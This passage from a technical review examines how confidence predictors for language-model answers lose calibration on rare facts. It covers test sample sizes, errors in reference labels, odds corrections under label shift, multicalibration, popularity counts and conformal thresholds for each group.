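Another reference point is a predictor with the same design and input activations, but trained on rare entities and tested on other rare entities. Suppose the predictor trained on popular facts has an AUROC of 0.60 on rare ones. If the one trained on rare facts reaches 0.80, the activations contain a usable signal that the predictor trained on popular facts did not learn. If both instead reach 0.80 and only the one trained on popular facts is overconfident, its ranking transferred and only its probabilities need adjusting.

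If both predictors score only 0.60, the activations may lack the signal, or the predictor trained on rare facts may have had too few right answers to learn from. At 5% accuracy, 2,000 training questions provide only 100 right answers. For a fair comparison, at least one version of the test should also limit the predictor trained on popular facts to 100 right answers.

### How many rare questions are enough

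There are also few correct answers to test a predictor on when the facts are rare. If a model has a 5% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, it will get 10 right on average, and anything from 5 to 16 would be unsurprising.

A sample of 200 questions with 10 right answers is enough to detect severe overconfidence. The standard error of the accuracy is only about 0.015, so a mean prediction of 0.45 is clearly too high. The ranking is measured much less precisely. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 on this sample has a standard error of about 0.085, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.97. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the standard error would be about 0.03. Matching that precision at 5% accuracy would take about 1,600 questions.

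The usual error bars, which rely on a normal approximation, are unreliable at such low accuracies. For 10 right answers out of 200, the approximation gives a 95% interval from 2.0% to 8.0%, while the Wilson interval, a method designed for proportions, gives 2.7% to 9.0%. If a model gets every question wrong, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the model's accuracy were certain to be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

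Several questions about the same entity provide less information than the same number about different entities, because a model that has learned one fact about an entity is more likely to have learned others. *ShadowBench*'s matched set of technology questions has about seven questions per entity. Resampling whole entities instead of single questions accounts for this dependence, but Bowyer and colleagues warn that standard corrections for grouped questions also fail when there are few groups.

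ECE also depends on the number of bins, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number grows with the sample size. Suppose a predictor gives 200 questions scores very close to 0.05, and these scores are exactly right. With ten bins of 20 answers each, most bins will contain zero, one or two correct answers, and the ECE will average about 0.036 from chance alone. That is small compared with an overconfidence of 0.40 but large compared with an accuracy of 5%. The difference between mean prediction and accuracy doesn't require bins, so it is safer for a small stratum.

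### When the reference answer is wrong

Reference answers are least reliable where few people have checked them. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) inspected more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets built on knowledge bases. On average, only 57% were correct. Some reference answers were wrong, such as "2005" for where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others were out of date or listed only one of several valid answers. Many of these questions require combining several facts, so the error rate is probably lower for single-fact questions such as PopQA's.

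Shared names make some questions impossible to grade fairly. The same audit included a question about George Wilson's occupation, but the name belongs to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a comic-strip character and several athletes. *Co-LMLM* (2026) gives a similar example in its analysis of errors on PopQA, "Who is the author of Rage?", a title that at least five books share. A model that names the author of a different *Rage* is marked wrong, and a predictor that gave the answer a high score then looks overconfident.

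Aliases cause related errors, such as when a grader rejects "Australian dollar" because the reference is "AUD". Even a grader that checks aliases may reject a correct name for an obscure person, because the knowledge base may not list that person's other names.

Rejecting right answers makes overconfidence look worse than it is, but only by the share of answers affected. For label errors to explain an overconfidence of 0.40, the grader would have to reject right answers on 40% of the questions. Accepting wrong answers does more damage to the ranking. Suppose a predictor's true AUROC is 0.90 on both popular and rare facts, and the grader accepts 4% of wrong answers, whatever their scores:

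| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 5% |
| Right answers among 200 | 160 | 10 |
| Wrong answers labelled right, on average | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Measured AUROC | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The same grader makes the ranking look much worse on rare facts than on common ones, although the ranking is equally good on both. A small check of the labels can easily miss an error rate like this. Chen and colleagues found no mistakes in 50 randomly chosen labels, but by the Wilson method the error rate could still be as high as 7%.

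Graders can also make more mistakes on obscure items. Ravikumar's language-model judge disagreed with the human annotator on 2% of the films and 22% of the toys. On toys, it marked wrong answers as correct about as often as it marked correct answers as wrong. Such errors roughly cancel out in an accuracy figure, but they still lower the measured AUROC if they are unrelated to the predictor's score.

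Better labels take a lot of work. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, rebuilt an OpenAI set of short factual questions because it contained wrong labels and redundant questions. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics and reconciled conflicting sources, which left 1,000 questions. On a tail stratum, where few answers are labelled right, it takes less work to check all of those by hand and a random sample of those labelled wrong. The checkers shouldn't see the predictor's scores, and they need to know what the label is supposed to mean. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) asks researchers to specify whether a label means that an answer matches the reference or that it is true.

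### Choices that hide the shift

Several common choices would make the predictor in the label-shift example look fine:

| What the tester does | What the tester sees | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the questions at random and reports one ECE | ECE of 0.04 | ECE of 0.40 on rare facts |
| Refits the probabilities on the same mix of questions | ECE of 0 | Overconfidence of 0.34 on rare facts |
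| Balances right and wrong answers in each stratum | Overconfidence of 0.20 on both popular and rare facts | Overconfidence of 0 on popular facts and 0.40 on rare ones |
| Reports only AUROC | 0.80 on both | Same as above |

The test questions need to keep their natural share of right answers. Balancing them sets accuracy to 50% in every stratum, so the test can't show whether the predictor misses a fall in accuracy between strata. Researchers often balance the training data, as Ni and colleagues did, but that is a separate choice that a test can evaluate. A balanced test sample is still useful for measuring AUROC precisely, as long as the tester computes overconfidence on the unbalanced sample.

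Discarding half-known entities, as Ferrando and colleagues did, can hide a different failure because it leaves only clear cases, on which the AUROC is usually too high.

Excluding questions that the model declines has a less predictable effect, because it removes different shares of each stratum. When Zong and colleagues told Llama 3 8B that it could say "I don't know", it answered only 0.2% of PopQA, or about 30 questions, while GPT-5 mini answered 29%. Testing a predictor only on those answers would mean using a different set of questions for each model, and Llama's set would leave almost no questions to divide into strata.

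## Correcting confidence for rare facts

Corrections differ mainly in the data they require. The least demanding needs only ungraded answers about rare facts, while others need graded answers, popularity counts or both. Some correct only the stated probabilities, and others can also improve the ranking.

### Adjusting the odds

Under label shift, a score is equally strong evidence on popular and rare facts, and only the starting odds differ. To correct a score, convert it to odds and multiply by:

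(odds of a right answer on rare facts) / (odds of a right answer on popular facts)

In the label-shift example, where accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the multiplier is (1/4)/4 = 1/16. The high score of 0.923 is equivalent to odds of 12 to 1, which the multiplier reduces to 0.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.429. The same calculation reduces the low score of 0.364 to 0.034. Both corrected scores now equal the model's accuracy at those scores. The mean prediction falls from 0.60 to 0.20, while the AUROC stays at 0.80.

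Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate accuracy on rare facts without grading any answers about them. In the example, 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones about popular facts get the high score. If those rates still hold on rare facts, and *q* is the unknown accuracy on them, the share of rare-fact answers with the high score is 0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*). That share is 42%, so *q* = (0.42 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.2. The method works even if the predictor is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as right and wrong answers get the high score at different rates.

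*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) contrasts this approach with an older one, due to Saerens and colleagues, that uses the probabilities themselves. The older method starts from the accuracy on popular facts, corrects every score, takes the mean corrected score as the new accuracy, and repeats. In the example, the estimate goes from 0.80 to 0.60, 0.45, 0.36 and 0.30, and eventually settles at 0.20. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the method can be relied on to reach the true value only if the classifier is fully calibrated and reasonably accurate on the new data. Checking the classifier's accuracy on rare facts requires grading some answers.

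The first method can magnify small errors. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns of this in the general form of the calculation. In the example, the last step divides by 0.60, the difference between the two rates. If a weaker predictor gave the high score to 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, it would divide by 0.20, and an error of 0.02 in the share of high scores would become an error of 0.10 in the accuracy. The rate for wrong answers is also hard to measure on popular facts, because the model makes few mistakes on them. With 200 wrong answers, the standard error of the 30% rate is about 3 points, which alone adds an error of about 0.04 to the estimate of *q*.

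### When label shift is the wrong assumption

In the earlier example where half of the wrong answers about rare facts get the high score, the share of high scores rises to 58%. The estimated accuracy is then (0.58 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.47, but the true accuracy is still 0.2. The correction changes the high score to 0.72, although only 31% of the answers with that score are right.

The ungraded scores don't reveal this mistake, because label shift with an accuracy of 0.47 would produce the same 58%. Covariate shift is easier to notice. In that example, only 10% of answers get the high score, so the estimate is −0.33, which is impossible. Rounding the estimate up to zero would set every score to zero and ruin a perfectly calibrated predictor.

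A predictor that gives many different scores allows a better check. Under label shift, the distribution of scores on rare facts must be a mixture of the distributions for right and wrong answers on popular facts. If no mixture fits, the label shift assumption is false. A good fit doesn't prove it true, because wrong answers on rare facts that score like right ones also produce a mixture that fits.

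Grading a small sample of answers about rare facts is safer. With 200 graded answers and an accuracy of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.03. But even with the exact accuracy, the label-shift formula can still give a wrong correction where label shift doesn't hold. Choosing the multiplier that makes the mean prediction on rare facts equal the measured accuracy is better. The table compares the overconfidence that remains in the three examples, and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

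| Correction | Label shift | More wrong answers score high | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Label-shift formula, accuracy estimated without grading | 0 | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Label-shift formula, true accuracy | 0 | 0.06 | −0.27 |
| Multiplier that matches the mean to the true accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Matching the mean doesn't make every score right. In the middle example, the multiplier is about 1/25, which changes the two scores to 0.33 and 0.02. The true accuracies are 0.31 and 0.05. These errors are small, and correcting each one separately would require enough graded answers at that score.

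The correction is less precise when accuracy is lower. With 10 right answers out of 200, the corrected high score would be 0.08 at the lower end of the Wilson interval and 0.23 at the upper end, assuming label shift. That range is wide, but all of it is far below 0.923.

### Calibrating groups separately

One multiplier for all rare facts is still crude, since a model can often guess an obscure person's country but seldom the director of an obscure film. Chen and colleagues, whose subgroup tests appeared in the previous section, also built a correction that finds groups automatically. They first fit a decision tree to group questions with similar errors in confidence, splitting them into eight groups by their embeddings (here, activations from the model's top layer). They then fit a separate isotonic regression in each group, which turns scores into probabilities with a step function that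 never decreases.

The table shows results for questions about who composed a piece of music, on the same scale as the earlier Brier scores and grouping losses.

| Model and source of confidence | Measure | Before | One calibration for all | Separate calibration by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, repeated answers | Brier score | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| Mistral 7B, repeated answers | Grouping loss | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
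| Mistral 7B, stated in words | Brier score | 0.642 | 0.171 | 0.133 |
| Mistral 7B, stated in words | Grouping loss | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| LLaMA 7B, repeated answers | Brier score | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| LLaMA 7B, repeated answers | Grouping loss | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.005 |

The published figures are 200 times larger. For Mistral with repeated answers, ordinary calibration cut the published Brier score from 24.17 to 20.27 but raised grouping loss from 0.95 to 1.14. The grouped version reached 18.98 and 0.0. For LLaMA, ordinary calibration nearly doubled grouping loss. Ordinary calibration can raise grouping loss because isotonic regression often gives the same probability to questions with a whole range of different scores.

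Measured grouping loss is only a lower bound, so a measurement of zero doesn't rule out a real loss. Chen and colleagues also seem to have measured it with groups from the same kind of tree that they used for the correction, so the measurement would miss any differences that such a tree can't detect. But when they checked groups defined by popularity and nationality, separate calibration still brought the curves closer to the diagonal than ordinary calibration did, even though the tree had no popularity counts.

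Splitting the questions into two groups gave most of the benefit. For the larger LLaMA 13B on composers, the Brier score was 0.153 with ordinary calibration, 0.133 with two groups and 0.130 with eight. With 64 groups it was still about 0.130, but the calibration loss was more than twice as high as with eight, as expected when each group has few questions to fit.

The correction did little where there was little grouping loss to remove. For Mistral on birth years, using repeated answers, the Brier score stayed at 0.051. On open-ended questions, such as why the sky is blue, LLaMA 13B's Brier score was slightly worse with separate calibration than with ordinary calibration. It was 0.207 instead of 0.195 on one set and 0.163 instead of 0.148 on a set of medical questions.

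All these results come from a random split of each dataset, so both the questions used to fit the correction and the test questions included obscure subjects. A tree fitted only on popular subjects would put obscure ones into the group they most resembled and apply that group's probabilities to them.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. In each group, 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 must be right, and likewise for every other score. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a predictor that is calibrated on average but underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis.

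Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a simple way to achieve it:

1. For every combination of group and score, compute the gap between the score and the share of right answers.
2. Find the combination where the squared gap, multiplied by the share of all answers it covers, is largest.
3. Replace the score there with the observed accuracy.
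4. Repeat until the remaining errors are below a chosen tolerance.

In the earlier mix of 9,000 popular facts and 1,000 rare ones, the groups are "popular" and "rare". The first step changes the 420 rare answers that score 0.923 to 0.429, which lowers the Brier score by 0.042 × 0.494² = 0.010. The second changes the other 580 rare answers from 0.364 to 0.034 and lowers it by another 0.006. The scores on popular facts were already right. Together, the two steps lower the Brier score from 0.124 to 0.108, and the predictor is then calibrated on both groups.

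The guarantee is weaker for small groups. The mean squared gap allowed in a group is the tolerance divided by the group's share of the calibration data. With a tolerance of 0.001, a group that makes up 10% of the data can have a mean squared gap of 0.01, or a typical gap of 0.1. At 1% of the data, the typical gap can be 0.32, and at 0.1%, any error is allowed. The guarantee doesn't cover groups absent from the calibration data.

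Fedorova and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 8B, which correctly answered 83% of MMLU's exam questions, 62% of TriviaQA's questions and 21% of PopQA's. They got the starting score by asking the model whether its own answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". They formed topic groups by clustering the questions' embeddings. They also formed groups based on the model's written reasoning, for example by whether it expressed uncertainty or seriously considered several answers. Another language model sorted the reasoning into these groups.

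A model's reasoning can help show which answers are more likely to be right, even among answers on the same topic with similar confidence scores. Among MMLU questions on computer security with a confidence of 70% to 80%, 75% of answers were right, so the predictor looked calibrated. But only 50% were right when the model had treated several answers as plausible in its reasoning, and 91% were right otherwise.

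The table gives Brier scores on PopQA after calibration on different sets of questions. Without calibration, the score was 0.382.

| Calibration data | Ordinary calibration | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both kinds of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |
| PopQA | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

Always predicting 0.21, the model's accuracy on PopQA, would give a Brier score of 0.166. Ordinary calibration on trivia and calibration by topic did not beat that score. Using the reasoning groups by themselves was the only method that did, and only slightly. Calibration on MMLU without reasoning groups was worse than no calibration, probably because it trained the predictor to rate most answers as likely to be right.

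Reasoning groups carried over from trivia to PopQA better than topic groups did, perhaps because uncertainty in the text means much the same for a trivia question as for one about an obscure film, while a topic found in trivia may have no counterpart in PopQA. Still, every method did better when calibrated on PopQA itself.

Ordinary calibration on PopQA also worsened the Brier score on MMLU, from 0.233 to 0.439, so a correction fitted on rare facts shouldn't be applied to popular ones.

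Using matching data didn't remove the need for groups either. After ordinary calibration on PopQA, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst topic was still 0.66. Using topic groups reduced it to 0.30. Fedorova and colleagues didn't group questions by popularity, so these results don't show how large the gap was for the most obscure subjects.

### Popularity as an input

One can also give the predictor a popularity count instead of dividing questions into groups. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that an answer is right from the language model's confidence and one or more of three counts: the subject's popularity, the answer's popularity and the number of articles that mention both.

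When the network had all three counts, the average ECE over the same six models and three kinds of question fell from 0.356 to 0.050, and the mean confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

The better calibration came from refitting the model's confidence on graded answers, not from adding popularity. In a control, the same network had an ECE of 0.052 with only the model's confidence as input, compared with 0.050 when it also had the number of shared articles. Adding that count did improve the ranking, raising the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

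The following table compares the network with and without the count of shared articles:

| Setting | Inputs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | Confidence | 0.052 | 0.158 | 0.840 |
| Balanced data | Confidence and shared articles | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.877 |
| Natural data | Confidence | 0.031 | 0.103 | 0.835 |
| Natural data | Confidence and shared articles | 0.041 | 0.081 | 0.876 |
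| Natural data, another model | Confidence | 0.114 | 0.126 | 0.830 |
| Natural data, another model | Confidence and shared articles | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.861 |
| Natural data, another kind of question | Confidence | 0.137 | 0.144 | 0.828 |
| Natural data, another kind of question | Confidence and shared articles | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.845 |

Ni and colleagues balanced a dataset if a model got less than 25% or more than 75% of it right. They discarded answers with the more common outcome until half of the remaining answers were right. They did this before dividing the data into training and test sets, so both had the same artificial accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 13% of birthplaces right. If balancing changed only the proportion of right answers, and not the kinds of examples among the right and wrong ones (label shift), a score of 0.50 from a network trained on its balanced data corresponds to a true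 chance of about 0.13. The ECE on balanced data therefore doesn't measure the calibration error a user would see.

The natural data kept the original share of correct answers in both training and testing. On this data, adding the count again improved the ranking but slightly raised the ECE. Isotonic regression on the confidence alone had the lowest ECE, at 0.017.

When Ni and colleagues fitted the network on one kind of question and tested it on another, the ECE rose to 0.137 without the count of how often the subject and answer appear together, and to 0.147 with it. The count still improved the ranking, but by less than half as much as before. So the count doesn't help the network predict what share of answers will be right on a new relation. These averages cover transfers in every direction among the three kinds of question and mix moves towards rarer subjects with moves towards more popular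 ones.

The most useful count, the number of articles that mention both the subject and the answer, is also the hardest to use on rare facts. For films, counting articles that mention both the film and the director comes close to checking the answer, and it raised the share of correct yes-no verdicts on the balanced data from 81.9% to 89.5%. For birthplaces, the share rose only from 68.7% to 69.9%. ChatGPT's correct birthplaces appeared with the player in a median of three articles and its wrong ones in a median of one, a small difference for telling them apart.

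The subject's popularity is the only one of the three counts available before the model answers, and it added little for any of the three kinds of question. On average, it raised the share of correct verdicts from 77.1% to 77.9%. Using the model's own estimates of all three counts raised the share to 79.0%, and using the real counts raised it to 83.7%.

### Thresholds set on popular facts

Suppose a developer wants at most 10% of the answers shown to users to be wrong. On popular facts, the developer can meet this target by showing only the answers with the high score. The system then answers 78% of the questions, and 7.7% of its answers are wrong.

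On rare facts, 57% of the answers that pass the same rule are wrong under label shift, and 69% if half of the wrong answers get the high score. The system declines more often than it does on popular facts, but not nearly often enough.

Limiting errors to 10% takes much stronger evidence on rare facts than on popular ones. A 90% chance of being right means odds of 9 to 1. Popular facts start at odds of 4 to 1, so a score needs to be only 2.25 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. Rare facts start at 1 to 4, so a score needs to be 36 times as common. This predictor's high score is three times as common, so no threshold can meet the 10% limit on rare facts. With corrected probabilities, the system would correctly decline every question about rare facts under that limit.

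The overall error rate can hide how often the system is wrong about rare facts. When 10% of questions are about rare facts, 10.5% of the system's answers are wrong, just over the limit. Rare facts make up 6% of the answers but 31% of the errors. If their share of questions rises to 30%, the overall error rate rises to 17%, although neither the model nor the predictor has changed.

### Guarantees for each group

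Conformal methods use graded examples to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on errors for new examples from the same population. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applies this to longer answers by splitting them into claims and removing those that score below the threshold. Its guarantee holds only on average over all inputs, and a drastic change in the inputs can invalidate it.

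Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested such a threshold on short biographies of people on Wikipedia, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tried to leave at most three false claims in each biography. With a single threshold, how often more than three remained depended on the person's page views. They then let the threshold vary across five ranges of page views, which brought the failure rate close to the target in all of them. The filter now kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

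This is the most direct evidence that calibration by popularity can work. It required graded biographies from every popularity range, including the smallest, which contained 1.5% of the people, or about 90 of the 5,890 biographies used to set the thresholds. Another language model graded the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia passages, so the guarantee applies to that model's verdicts.

More recent methods also answer less in order to provide guarantees for each group. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives each group its own threshold, and small groups get stricter ones that remove more claims. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss of answers on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups shifted,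 a single threshold exceeded its 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for groups based on subject and difficulty eliminated the violations for two of three small models on one science test, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, one of those two models declined every question.

Difficulty mattered more than subject in that experiment. When Salem and colleagues stopped using difficulty to define the groups, violations returned to 11%, the same rate as with a single threshold. Popularity might serve the same purpose as difficulty for factual questions, but they didn't test it.

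Small groups of answers may not get any guarantee. With the test Salem and colleagues use, it takes at least 29 answers to show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is at most 10%, even if all of them are right. Testing five groups at once with the same overall confidence raises the minimum to 44 answers per group. If a model is right 5% of the time on rare facts, a predictor would have to be very good to select 44 right answers in a row.

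Making the groups ever smaller doesn't produce a guarantee for each question. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for individual prompts are impossible with finite data unless strong assumptions are made.

If graded answers are available only for popular facts, a method can sometimes reweight them to resemble the new questions. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to certify both that the system will answer at least a chosen share of the new questions and that at most a chosen share of its answers will be wrong. If the data can't support both guarantees, the method certifies no threshold, as happened in the move from questions about Wikipedia passages to questions about news articles.

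The method assumes covariate shift and a limit on how many times more common any type of question can be in the new data than in the old. In simulations where Liu and colleagues supplied the exact weights, it certified a threshold in 583 of 1,024 settings, and its guarantees always held. With estimated weights, it certified a threshold in only 8. A dataset that contains only famous people violates the limit, because reweighting can't make up for having no data on obscure people. A guarantee for obscure people therefore requires grading at least some answers about them.
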